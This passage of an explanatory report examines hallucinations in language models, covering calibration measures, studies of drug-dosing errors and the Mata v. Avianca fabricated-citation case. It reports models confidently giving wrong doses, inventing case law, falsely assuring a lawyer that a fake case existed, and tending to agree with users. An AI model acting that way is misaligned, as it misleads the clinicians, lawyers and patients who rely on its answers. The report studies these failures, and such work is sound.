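# Hallucinated drug doses, fabricated legal citations and unjustified confidence in large language models: causes and remedies

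## What counts as a hallucination, and how is unjustified confidence measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and doctors and lawyers use them for work in which one wrong detail can injure a patient or lose a case. Their answers are fluent and many are right, but some give a wrong drug dose or cite a nonexistent court decision in the same confident tone as the rest of the text. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

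Researchers disagree about why the errors persist. Some think today's models have learned too little, and that more text and bigger models will close the gaps. Others think the main problem is a mismatch between a model's confidence and its knowledge, or a failure to weigh evidence. Testing either view requires first deciding what counts as a hallucination, and researchers have counted quite different things.

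### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, put a thousand English words at roughly 1,300 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

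Given the text "The Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in", a model will put nearly all of its probability on 1954, because that date appears with the case throughout the training text. For an obscure bankruptcy appeal, the probability may spread across thirty different years. The basic procedure doesn't look up the year in either case. It still picks a token for the obscure appeal, and the resulting sentence is just as grammatical and sounds just as confident.

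The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in this collection marks statements as true or false. It contains only examples of fluent language. Some facts recur in thousands of documents, while others, called singletons, appear exactly once. Scale means the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it.

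Post-training comes later and uses example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. During this stage, a model can also learn abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. One side effect of post-training, according to Sharpton and colleagues, is a systematic tendency to agree with the user.

Many products add retrieval to a trained model. When a user asks a question, a search system fetches documents that seem relevant, and the software gives them to the model with the question so that it can answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of legal research products, compares this to an open-book exam. But the documents may be out of date, come from the wrong jurisdiction or contradict one another. Someone or something then has to weigh the evidence, deciding how far to believe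 a claim based on how reliable and authoritative its sources are and whether they agree.

### Four ways an answer can fail

The most obvious failure is stating a false fact. For example, a model might say that the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen for a healthy adult is 8 grams, which is twice the usual limit. *Hallucination-Free?* gives another example, in which a model tells a user that there is no right to same-sex marriage in the United States.

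A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, article or guideline that does not exist. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers did their research with ChatGPT and filed a submission that relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and at least five other nonexistent decisions. When the court asked questions, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. A federal judge in New York fined them $5,000 in June 2023. The medical counterpart is a dose recommendation that cites a nonexistent journal article, with authors and a year. Sharpton and colleagues explain that a model asked for a reference may generate citation-like text whether or not the citation exists.

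A citation is misgrounded when the source is real but does not support what the model attributes to it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives a medical example in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model writes in its summary that the agency rejected it. *Hallucination-Free?* gives a legal example in which the correct statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. Misgrounding is harder to catch than fabrication because checking that the case exists does not reveal the error. The news report *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a real instance, a brief with seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings named or misrepresented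 them. The lawyer had asked Claude to correct bad quotations in an earlier draft, then filed the result without reading it.

One filing can contain several of these failures. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Charlotin's running database of court decisions, lists ten instances of fabricated case law in *Mata*, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented cases.

The remaining failure is unjustified confidence in a correct answer, which is easy to miss. Imagine that a model, asked for the pediatric dose of a rarely used drug, gives the correct figure without qualification, but gives some other figure in six of nine further attempts. Or imagine that it correctly dates an obscure appeal to 1987, also without qualification, after assigning that year a probability of only 30 percent. A grader would mark both answers correct, but neither should have been stated so confidently. When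 OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of OpenAI's own researchers, it got three different dates, all wrong. Had one been right, the confidence behind it would have been no better justified. The problem persists in newer systems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its model Opus 5 confidently stated an answer about which it was unsure.

### False, or merely unsupported?

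Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summarization then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word increasingly came to mean a false statement about the world.

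These are different faults, and an example from Liu and colleagues shows how judgments of them can conflict. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions may not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify the reference used to judge claims and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

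A statement can be true but unsupported. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a manuscript completion date that is not in the reference text. The date may well be accurate. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further and counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. An answer can also be wrong even when its source is real. One legal research product gave a wrong answer based on a real, still valid decision because that decision described the rule in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has since overturned.

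Whether it matters more that a statement is true or that its source supports it depends on the task. A hospital discharge summary that lists a penicillin allergy absent from the patient's chart is a bad summary, even if the patient later turns out to have the allergy. Someone who asks for a maximum dose wants the true figure, so a faithful quotation from a withdrawn leaflet doesn't help. A definition for both medicine and law has to cover both faults, so a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model relies on.

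Some narrower definitions of hallucination make a product look more reliable than it is. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its research tool. *Hallucination-Free?* describes a test in which the same tool was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool offered a real case and linked to it, but a different judge had written the decision. The search had probably matched the name to a plaintiff called William Luther. The test dates from 2024, but the problem lies in the definition, because this answer contains no hallucination if only nonexistent cases count.

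In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use "hallucination" more narrowly, for confident errors only. A wrong answer with an honest "I'm not sure" attached no longer qualifies. Applying this definition requires measuring a model's confidence as well as whether its answer is correct.

### Calibration, worked on ten answers

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent of them are correct.

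The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,acc(b) - conf(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here *B* is the number of bins, *n<sub>b</sub>* the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* the total number of answers, *acc(b)* the share of answers in the bin that are right, and *conf(b)* their average confidence. Zero is perfect. Take ten invented answers:

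| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 |

The calibration error is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.26. On average, confidence misses accuracy by 26 percentage points. The overall averages hide this almost completely: mean confidence is 66 percent and six of the ten answers are right. Overconfidence in the top row and underconfidence in the middle one nearly cancel, and the absolute value in the formula stops them from doing so. (Ten answers are far too few in practice. The single answer in the bottom row can only be right or wrong, so even a perfect forecaster would show a gap there.)

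Confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check. If all ten figures were replaced with 60 percent, the calibration error would drop to zero because six of the ten answers are right, but every answer would have the same score. Yona and colleagues use this case, a constant 60 percent, to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

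The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The original ten answers, six right and four wrong, form 24 such pairs and score 13.5/24, or 0.56. Perfect separation scores 1, while random guessing and a flat 60 percent confidence both score 0.5.

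### Three kinds of confidence

All of this presupposes a number for the model's confidence, and there are at least three places to look for one.

The model already computes token probabilities to choose its words, and these can be used to measure its confidence. On a multiple-choice question, this is easy to calculate by dividing the largest of the probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D by the sum of all four. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because "500 mg," "500 milligrams" and "half a gram" split the probability of a single dose among them, and a high probability may reflect how common a phrase is more than how likely the claim is to be true. Companies that sell access to their models also tend to withhold these probabilities.

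When a user asks the model how sure it is, the model responds with a percentage, such as "85%". It generates this figure the same way it generates any other text, so the figure need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

Most readers can judge a model's confidence only from the tone of its prose. "The dose is 500 mg" implies more confidence than "I believe the dose may be 500 mg," but how much more depends on the reader. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten people in each of seven languages to give a lower and an upper bound for how sure a model sounded. The English bounds were 23 points apart on average. Japanese readers gave the most confident phrasings lower scores than readers of any other language.

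The same researchers compared the measures on 23 small to medium-sized open model variants and found that they disagreed. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best calibrated, followed by tone and then the stated percentage. The stated percentages clustered on multiples of five. Some of the confidence the models expressed in words was below 25 percent on questions with four options, even though a blind guess would be right 25 percent of the time. In a smaller check with free-text answers, tone was slightly better calibrated than token probability, but their calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54 were too large for either measure to be reliable.

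The ranking also changes between tests. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 mini on two sets of factual questions. On SimpleQA, where it answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, the calibration error was 0.29 for its stated percentages and 0.48 for the confidence conveyed by its ordinary tone. On the easier NQ-Open set, the order reversed, with an error of 0.32 for stated percentages and 0.25 for tone. Calling a model "well calibrated" therefore means little without specifying how its confidence was expressed and which questions it was tested on.

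### Why published rates differ

The rate of wrong answers depends on which questions are included in the denominator. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer 10. Its error rate, wrong answers as a share of all questions, is 30 percent. Its hallucination rate, wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Of the 90 questions it attempted, it got 33 percent wrong.

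All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A hospital can use the error rate to estimate how often a query will end in a wrong answer. A doctor who already has an answer on the screen can use the share of attempts to judge how far to trust it. The hallucination rate covers only the queries that the model does not answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to these instead of declining.

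The table compares that model with a second invented one and two real OpenAI models from 2025. The counts for the real models come from the SimpleQA results that OpenAI reported.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% | 33% |
| Invented model B | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 90% | 9% |
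| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 33% | 54% |

Model B is by far the better source, but it has the worse hallucination rate because it almost never declines the few questions it cannot answer correctly. The two OpenAI models answer about the same number of questions correctly on this test, but one gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other. Accuracy alone does not show this difference.

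Sources use the term "hallucination rate" differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual recall, uses it as defined here. OpenAI's page and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) use "rate of hallucination" for the plain error rate. For the same answers, Model A would have a rate of 75 percent under one convention and 30 percent under the other.

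A single rate can also hide a change in behavior. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to sources, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 would therefore look better than Mythos 5 on accuracy alone, but worse on error rate alone.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Graders for the benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) mark a cautious answer as no hallucination and put mistakes that do not involve an unsupported fact in a separate category. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* gathered 21 sources but gave no pooled rate, partly because their definitions of hallucination differed.

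## How often do language models get drug doses wrong?

Published error rates for drug doses range from about 1 percent to about 60 percent, partly because researchers have set very different tasks. Some asked models for textbook facts about transplant drugs, some asked whether a person who had already taken a painkiller could take more, and some had a model write the whole drug list for a patient in intensive care. The studies also tested different models, from 2023 chatbots that few people still use to models released in 2026.

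A medication order specifies the drug, the amount, the form (such as a tablet or an injection), the route into the body and how often the patient takes it. A child's dose usually depends on weight, and a patient with failing kidneys may need less of a drug because the body clears it slowly. An error in just one of these details can injure the patient.

### A worked dose for a child

Hospitals give acetaminophen into a vein for pain and fever. For children aged 2 to 12, the US label sets the dose at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every six hours, or 12.5 mg/kg every four hours, and caps the daily total at 75 mg/kg. The solution contains 10 mg per milliliter. On the six-hourly schedule, a child who weighs 14 kg needs

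$$15\ \text{mg/kg} \times 14\ \text{kg} = 210\ \text{mg}, \qquad \frac{210\ \text{mg}}{10\ \text{mg/mL}} = 21\ \text{mL}$$

Four doses add up to 840 mg a day, which is under this child's limit of 75 × 14 = 1,050 mg.

A model that answers from memory has to recall 15 mg/kg. If it recalls 25 instead, it can do every later step correctly and still arrive at 350 mg. Checking the multiplication won't reveal this memory error. If the model recalls 15 but multiplies it by 14 and gets 310, it has made a calculation error, which anyone with a calculator can catch.

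Decimal-point errors are usually calculation errors too, and they can do more harm. Someone who misplaces the decimal point by one place, or reads the milligrams as milliliters, draws up 210 mL and gives the child ten times the correct dose. The label warns about this confusion. People made such mistakes long before chatbots existed. The 2012 review *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the example of adrenaline, which comes in two strengths that differ tenfold, so swapping their volumes during a resuscitation can kill the patient.

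A model can confuse the daily limit with the single dose even when its recall and arithmetic are correct. It multiplies the daily limit of 75 mg/kg by the patient's weight of 14 kg and recommends all 1,050 mg at once, five times the proper dose.

Real answers can combine these errors. In *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked Claude how to dose the antibiotic meropenem for a 10 kg two-year-old on a kidney replacement machine. Claude recommended a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg a day, but the experts' range works out at 800 to 1,200 mg. It then converted its own figure to 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour, plainly a decimal error, since the correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who followed the daily figure would give the child at most half the minimum dose, while one who programmed the hourly figure into a pump would give more than 3,000 mg a day. Claude didn't show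 how it reached the daily dose, so nobody can tell whether it misremembered something or miscalculated.

### Recalling facts and doing arithmetic

The better models were already good at dose arithmetic in 2024, at least when the question supplied the figures. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine calculations to three models and 101 children's nurses. In one, a doctor orders 10 mg/kg of a painkiller for a 10 kg child, the bottle contains 1.25 g per 5 mL, and the correct answer is 0.4 mL. GPT-4o and Claude got all nine right, the small open model Llama 3 8B got six, and the nurses averaged 93 percent. Nine questions are too few to establish a reliable error rate, but they test arithmetic alone, because nobody had to remember a dose.

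GPT-4o did much worse when it had to supply the facts itself. Henry, Xu and colleagues ran three tests on it in the summer of 2025 for *Large language models management of medications*. They first asked it to list every strength and form available in the United States for each of 290 drugs, and compared its answers with a standard drug database. The model gave a complete and correct list for 138 drugs, or 48 percent. Across all 290, it left out 358 real products and invented 330. Drugs that come in more versions tended to have more errors, with an average of 0.8 per drug for those with fewer than five versions and 6.1 for those with more than ten.

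The same researchers then had GPT-4o write full orders for 38 drugs, and two pharmacists checked them. Six orders contained a drug error. For the antidepressant bupropion, the model wrote 150 mg twice a day, which suits the sustained-release tablet, but it didn't specify "sustained release." The order therefore implied the ordinary tablet, which doesn't come in that strength. The model also ordered the blood pressure drug hydralazine twice a day when the pharmacists wanted it given at least three times a day, and it gave no strength for an eye drop. Other orders had the right drug details but used abbreviations that safety guidance discourages, or an invented one that would mean "four times daily with meals." Twenty-five of the 38 orders had neither kind of error.

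In the last test, GPT-4o looked for harmful interactions in 83 lists of three to six drugs. It averaged 55 percent correct from memory and 69 percent when it could run one web search. But on lists with no interaction, the search lowered the median score from 100 percent to 40 percent, because the model began to report interactions that were not in the reference database. A doctor who relied on the model with search would miss fewer real interactions but would change some prescriptions unnecessarily.

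Newer models still make errors of recall, and brand names seem to cause many of them. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 read Indian outpatient prescriptions. Each model invented between 446 and 600 medication entries over roughly 600 readings, or about one per reading at the worst. Few of these were entirely made-up drugs. More often the model copied a real line from the prescription but attached the wrong active ingredient, which it had to infer because the sheet doesn't print it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found the same fault in Britain. Three patients' records listed Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate. The system mistook it for a calcium channel blocker, for an opioid and for a product containing the blood thinner clopidogrel.

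Factual errors, the kind a lookup in an official drug dictionary would fix, made up only 14 percent of the failures in the British evaluation.

### Applying a rule the model already has

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the remaining failures. It tested eight models on 230 questions about adult doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The right answer to each was "yes," "no" or "not enough information," according to the US product labels, and two annotators working separately agreed on 222 of the 230. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted.

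The models got between 45 and 62 percent right. Answering "no" every time would have scored 50 percent. Of the 114 doses that the labels prohibit, the models approved between 14 and 60.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day because the total matched the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg. It did not apply the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg, which is the error in the worked example above.

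The researchers also repeated the test with the label's dosing facts in the prompt, so that the models had nothing to remember, and again with a checklist telling the models to check doses, times and missing details. Two of the eight models came out in 2026:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
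| GPT-5.4-mini, with label facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, question only | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with label facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |

The label facts helped GPT-5.6 Terra answer more questions correctly, but it approved just as many prohibited doses as before, and GPT-5.4-mini approved more. Both models became worse at identifying questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as the time of the last dose. The checklist stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving any prohibited dose, but the model then answered only about 31 of the 188 answerable questions correctly.

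Too little training text is a poor explanation for mistakes about a rule that is in the prompt. Larger models did not consistently make fewer mistakes. The versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters approved 29, 14 and 25 percent of the prohibited doses, respectively. All three are small by current standards, so these results provide little evidence about the largest models. A perfectly calibrated model could still misapply a rule, but users could at least have used its stated confidence to judge the risk of error. These models were poorly calibrated, with calibration errors between 0.23 and 0.41, and their stated confidence was only modestly lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

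### Kidney disease and intensive care

To adjust a dose for poor kidney function, a model must recall the drug's limits and apply them to a particular patient. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots whether any dose needed changing in the discharge medication of 100 older patients. The questions were asked in English and German on two dates, and one pharmacist scored all 1,600 answers. ChatGPT did best in English, with a median score of 76 percent, and Gemini did worst in German, with 43 percent.

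These percentages measure more than whether the doses were correct, because the score also includes points for completeness, good references and advising the reader to consult a professional. Three of the four chatbots scored lower as kidney function got worse, and the potential for harm rose, though it stayed mild on average. Only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the study has the least data on the patients for whom a wrong dose matters most. The chatbots date from October 2024.

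Hambrick and colleagues tested chatbots on such patients directly, but with only three cases. Six investigators agreed on the right antibiotic doses, then put the same questions to the free versions of six chatbots between July and September 2025. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, matched the investigators' doses 94 percent of the time. Claude, Copilot and Perplexity each scored 69 percent, ChatGPT 50 percent and Gemini 28 percent. The investigators' doses sometimes differed from those in LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Measured against LexiComp, Claude fell to 28 percent and OpenEvidence to 72 percent.

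ChatGPT also gave different doses when an investigator asked it the same question three times in fresh sessions. The highest daily dose was on average nearly six times the lowest. Bertsche found no significant change in overall scores over eight days, but individual answers can change while the average over 100 patients stays level.

Hambrick and colleagues found acknowledgements of uncertainty in all 18 of Claude's main answers and in none of ChatGPT's 18. Including them was more honest, but a warning on every answer doesn't help a doctor decide which ones to check.

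The most alarming figures come from intensive care and from models that are now outdated. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2023 write complete drug regimens for seven invented patients with conditions such as sepsis and pneumonia. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every regimen without knowing which model had written it. The pharmacists reported a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3 percent of reviews for GPT-4, 28.6 percent for Llama 2, 38.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 57.1 percent for Claude 2.

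The paper's abstract presents these as percentages of regimens, but they are percentages of 49 reviews, because each model wrote seven regimens and seven pharmacists reviewed each one. GPT-4's figure represents eight reviews that warned of mortal danger, all about the same three regimens. The other 13 reviews of those regimens saw no such danger. At least one pharmacist objected to each regimen from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Most of the drugs that reviewers struck out were suboptimal choices, such as a twice-daily pill where a once-daily one would do, and outright errors were much rarer.

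### Wrong, missing or vague

Wrong doses, missing doses and vague answers are all failures, but they carry different risks. Kudaş (2026), in *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?*, scored them separately. Two pharmacists and a physician graded answers to 150 questions about drugs that prevent rejection of a transplanted kidney. Depending on the model, 85 to 91 percent of answers were correct and specific enough to act on. Another 7 to 12 percent were correct but too vague, such as advice to "monitor levels" that left out whether the level would rise or fall. Between 1.3 and 4.7 percent were wrong in a way that could cause harm. Counting vague answers as failures would raise GPT-5.1's failure rate from 1.3 to 8.7 percent.

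The study's method is better than its data. Kudaş describes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as "simulated next-generation models," so it is unclear what produced the answers. The results by topic also add up to 148 or 152 questions per model, not 150. The low error rates are therefore weak evidence.

*Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* shows why the separation matters. It covers how long a patient should stop taking a blood thinner before regional anesthesia, including injections close to the spine. Stopping too late risks a serious bleed, and stopping too early leaves the patient exposed to clots. Two chatbots followed the 2025 US guideline about equally often, but they went wrong in different ways:

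| Chatbot | Matches guideline | Too short (dangerous) | Too long (overcautious) | No time given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64% | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Gemini | 62% | 12% | 22% | 4% |

Whenever ChatGPT gave a wrong time, it was too short. Its omissions at least send the doctor back to the guideline.

The painkiller questions show the same problem in a 2026 model. GPT-5.6 Terra approved 15 percent of the prohibited doses and correctly rejected 48 percent. For nearly all of the rest, it presumably asked for more information when it already had enough to reject the dose. Asking is safer than approving, but someone who has the tablets may take them anyway. Hambrick and colleagues, by contrast, counted a missing recommendation as disagreement, so Claude lost points when it declined to name a dose.

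### How recent is the evidence?

Most dosing studies test models that are at least a year old. The table lists the newest model in each.

| Study | Newest model, and when tested | Cases | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | 7 patients | 7 pharmacists |
| Levin and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | 9 calculations | Fixed answers |
| Bertsche | GPT-4o, 2024 | 100 patients | 1 pharmacist |
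| Henry and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | 290 drugs, 38 orders, 83 drug lists | Drug database, 2 pharmacists |
| Hambrick and colleagues | GPT-5, 2025 | 3 patients | 6 investigators |
| Kudaş | GPT-5.1 (described as simulated), 2025 | 150 questions | 2 pharmacists, 1 physician |
| Kousar and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, 2026 | 230 questions | 2 annotators using drug labels |

Of these studies, only the one by Kousar and colleagues gives an error rate for dosing decisions by 2026 models, and it covers two nonprescription drugs in adults. The studies of children's doses, kidney failure and complete intensive care regimens tested models from 2025 or earlier.

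Other work from 2026 touches on dosing but doesn't establish how often models get doses wrong. *RxEval* (2026) had 16 models choose the drug, dose and route for hospital patients, and found oversights and faulty reasoning even in frontier models. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), which now includes results for GPT-5.6 Luna, had two reviewers rate that model's judgments on 12 patient profiles. Ratings rose on all five dimensions when the model could use retrieval, but average ratings don't measure how many doses were dangerous.

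Exam results have improved much faster. According to *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), the leading models of June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, scored near the ceiling on Japan's licensing exam for pharmacists. It is reasonable to expect these models to give more accurate doses than GPT-4o, but how much more accurate is unknown. Exam questions usually include every detail needed to answer them, while the people asking about painkillers on Reddit often left one out.

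### Documented harm, and errors nobody records

The best-known case of a patient poisoned after consulting a chatbot involved a salt substitute rather than a medicine. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

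The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not establish that it recommended bromide as a food, as many retellings claim. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an older version, what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the patient got a similar reply, it may have contained no false statements but left out the health warning he needed.

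Medicine has no counterpart to Charlotin's database of court decisions. A lawyer who cites an invented case does so in a public filing, the opponent has every reason to look it up, and the judge may explain the error in a published order. Doctors and patients ask chatbots about doses in accounts that outsiders cannot read. Patients' charts are confidential, hospitals keep most incident reports internal, and US law makes confidential the reports they send to patient safety organizations.

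Official reporting systems are also poorly suited to counting these errors. Regulators collect reports about drugs and medical devices, but Bertsche points out that general-purpose chatbots are not legally medical devices. Hambrick and colleagues note that the clinician remains responsible for the order, so a wrong dose that began with a chatbot can be recorded as an ordinary prescribing mistake. It would then be hard to find among the many others. Chase and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.8 million adverse drug events a year among hospital patients.

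Underdoses are probably the hardest errors to notice. If the two-year-old in the meropenem case had been a real patient and had received less than half the recommended amount, the infection might have worsened, and the staff could easily have blamed the infection rather than the dose. Errors that a pharmacist catches leave even less evidence. Journals tend to publish strange cases like the bromide poisoning and would rarely publish one about a doubled dose of a common drug. Nobody can convert a benchmark's error rate into a number of injured patients without counts of the questions people ask, the doses they take and the mistakes someone intercepts.

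## How common are invented legal citations, and who files them?

Court records sometimes document an invented citation from the first prompt to the fine. The most detailed account is still from *Mata v. Avianca*, in which the lawyer gave the court his exchanges with ChatGPT. Judge Castel (2023) discussed them at length in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

### From the first prompt to the fine

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, an international treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search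 engine."

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. The answer supported this position in general terms but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for more cases, wording each request as if such decisions existed. ChatGPT supplied names, citations and excerpts, and Schwartz put them into a filing on March 1, 2023, without having seen the full text of any of the opinions.

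Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* without finding it, and testified that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. ChatGPT generated that reply by the same text prediction as the citation, so the reply did not verify that the case existed.

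Schwartz first suggested that ChatGPT had assured him the cases were real before he filed them or the purported copies. He later said he had asked only in May, when he already suspected they were fake. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Besides the $5,000 fine, he ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's objection.

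### One citation, taken apart

The full citation was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It follows a standard format that gives the case name, volume, reporter, page, court and year, so anyone who has read a few hundred citations can make up a convincing one.

| Part | What it means | Why it looks right | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | The parties | A real surname and a real airline | The court has had no party called Varghese since at least 2010 |
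| 925 | Volume number | The series runs to 999 volumes | The volume exists |
| F.3d | Federal Reporter, third series | It publishes federal appeals decisions | The series exists |
| 1339 | First page | Volumes often run past 1,000 pages | The page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts on page 1291 |
| 11th Cir. | The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia | A real court | *Azar* comes from a different court, the D.C. Circuit |
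| 2019 | Year of decision | It fits the volume | *Azar* is also from 2019 |

Nearly every part of the citation is acceptable on its own, but the citation is false because no case has them all. The only way to find that out is to look up the page.

Another citation that ChatGPT invented was even closer to a real one. It gave *Petersen v. Iran Air* as 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012). The volume, page, court and year are those of a real decision, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, so checking them without the case name would not have revealed the error.

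Some invented citations contain pieces of real ones. The fake *Varghese* opinion cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237, but the real Supreme Court case of that name is at 516 U.S. 217. It also cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* at 330 B.R. 466, but the real decision is at 330 F.3d 111. Both citations have the correct volume number but the wrong reporter.

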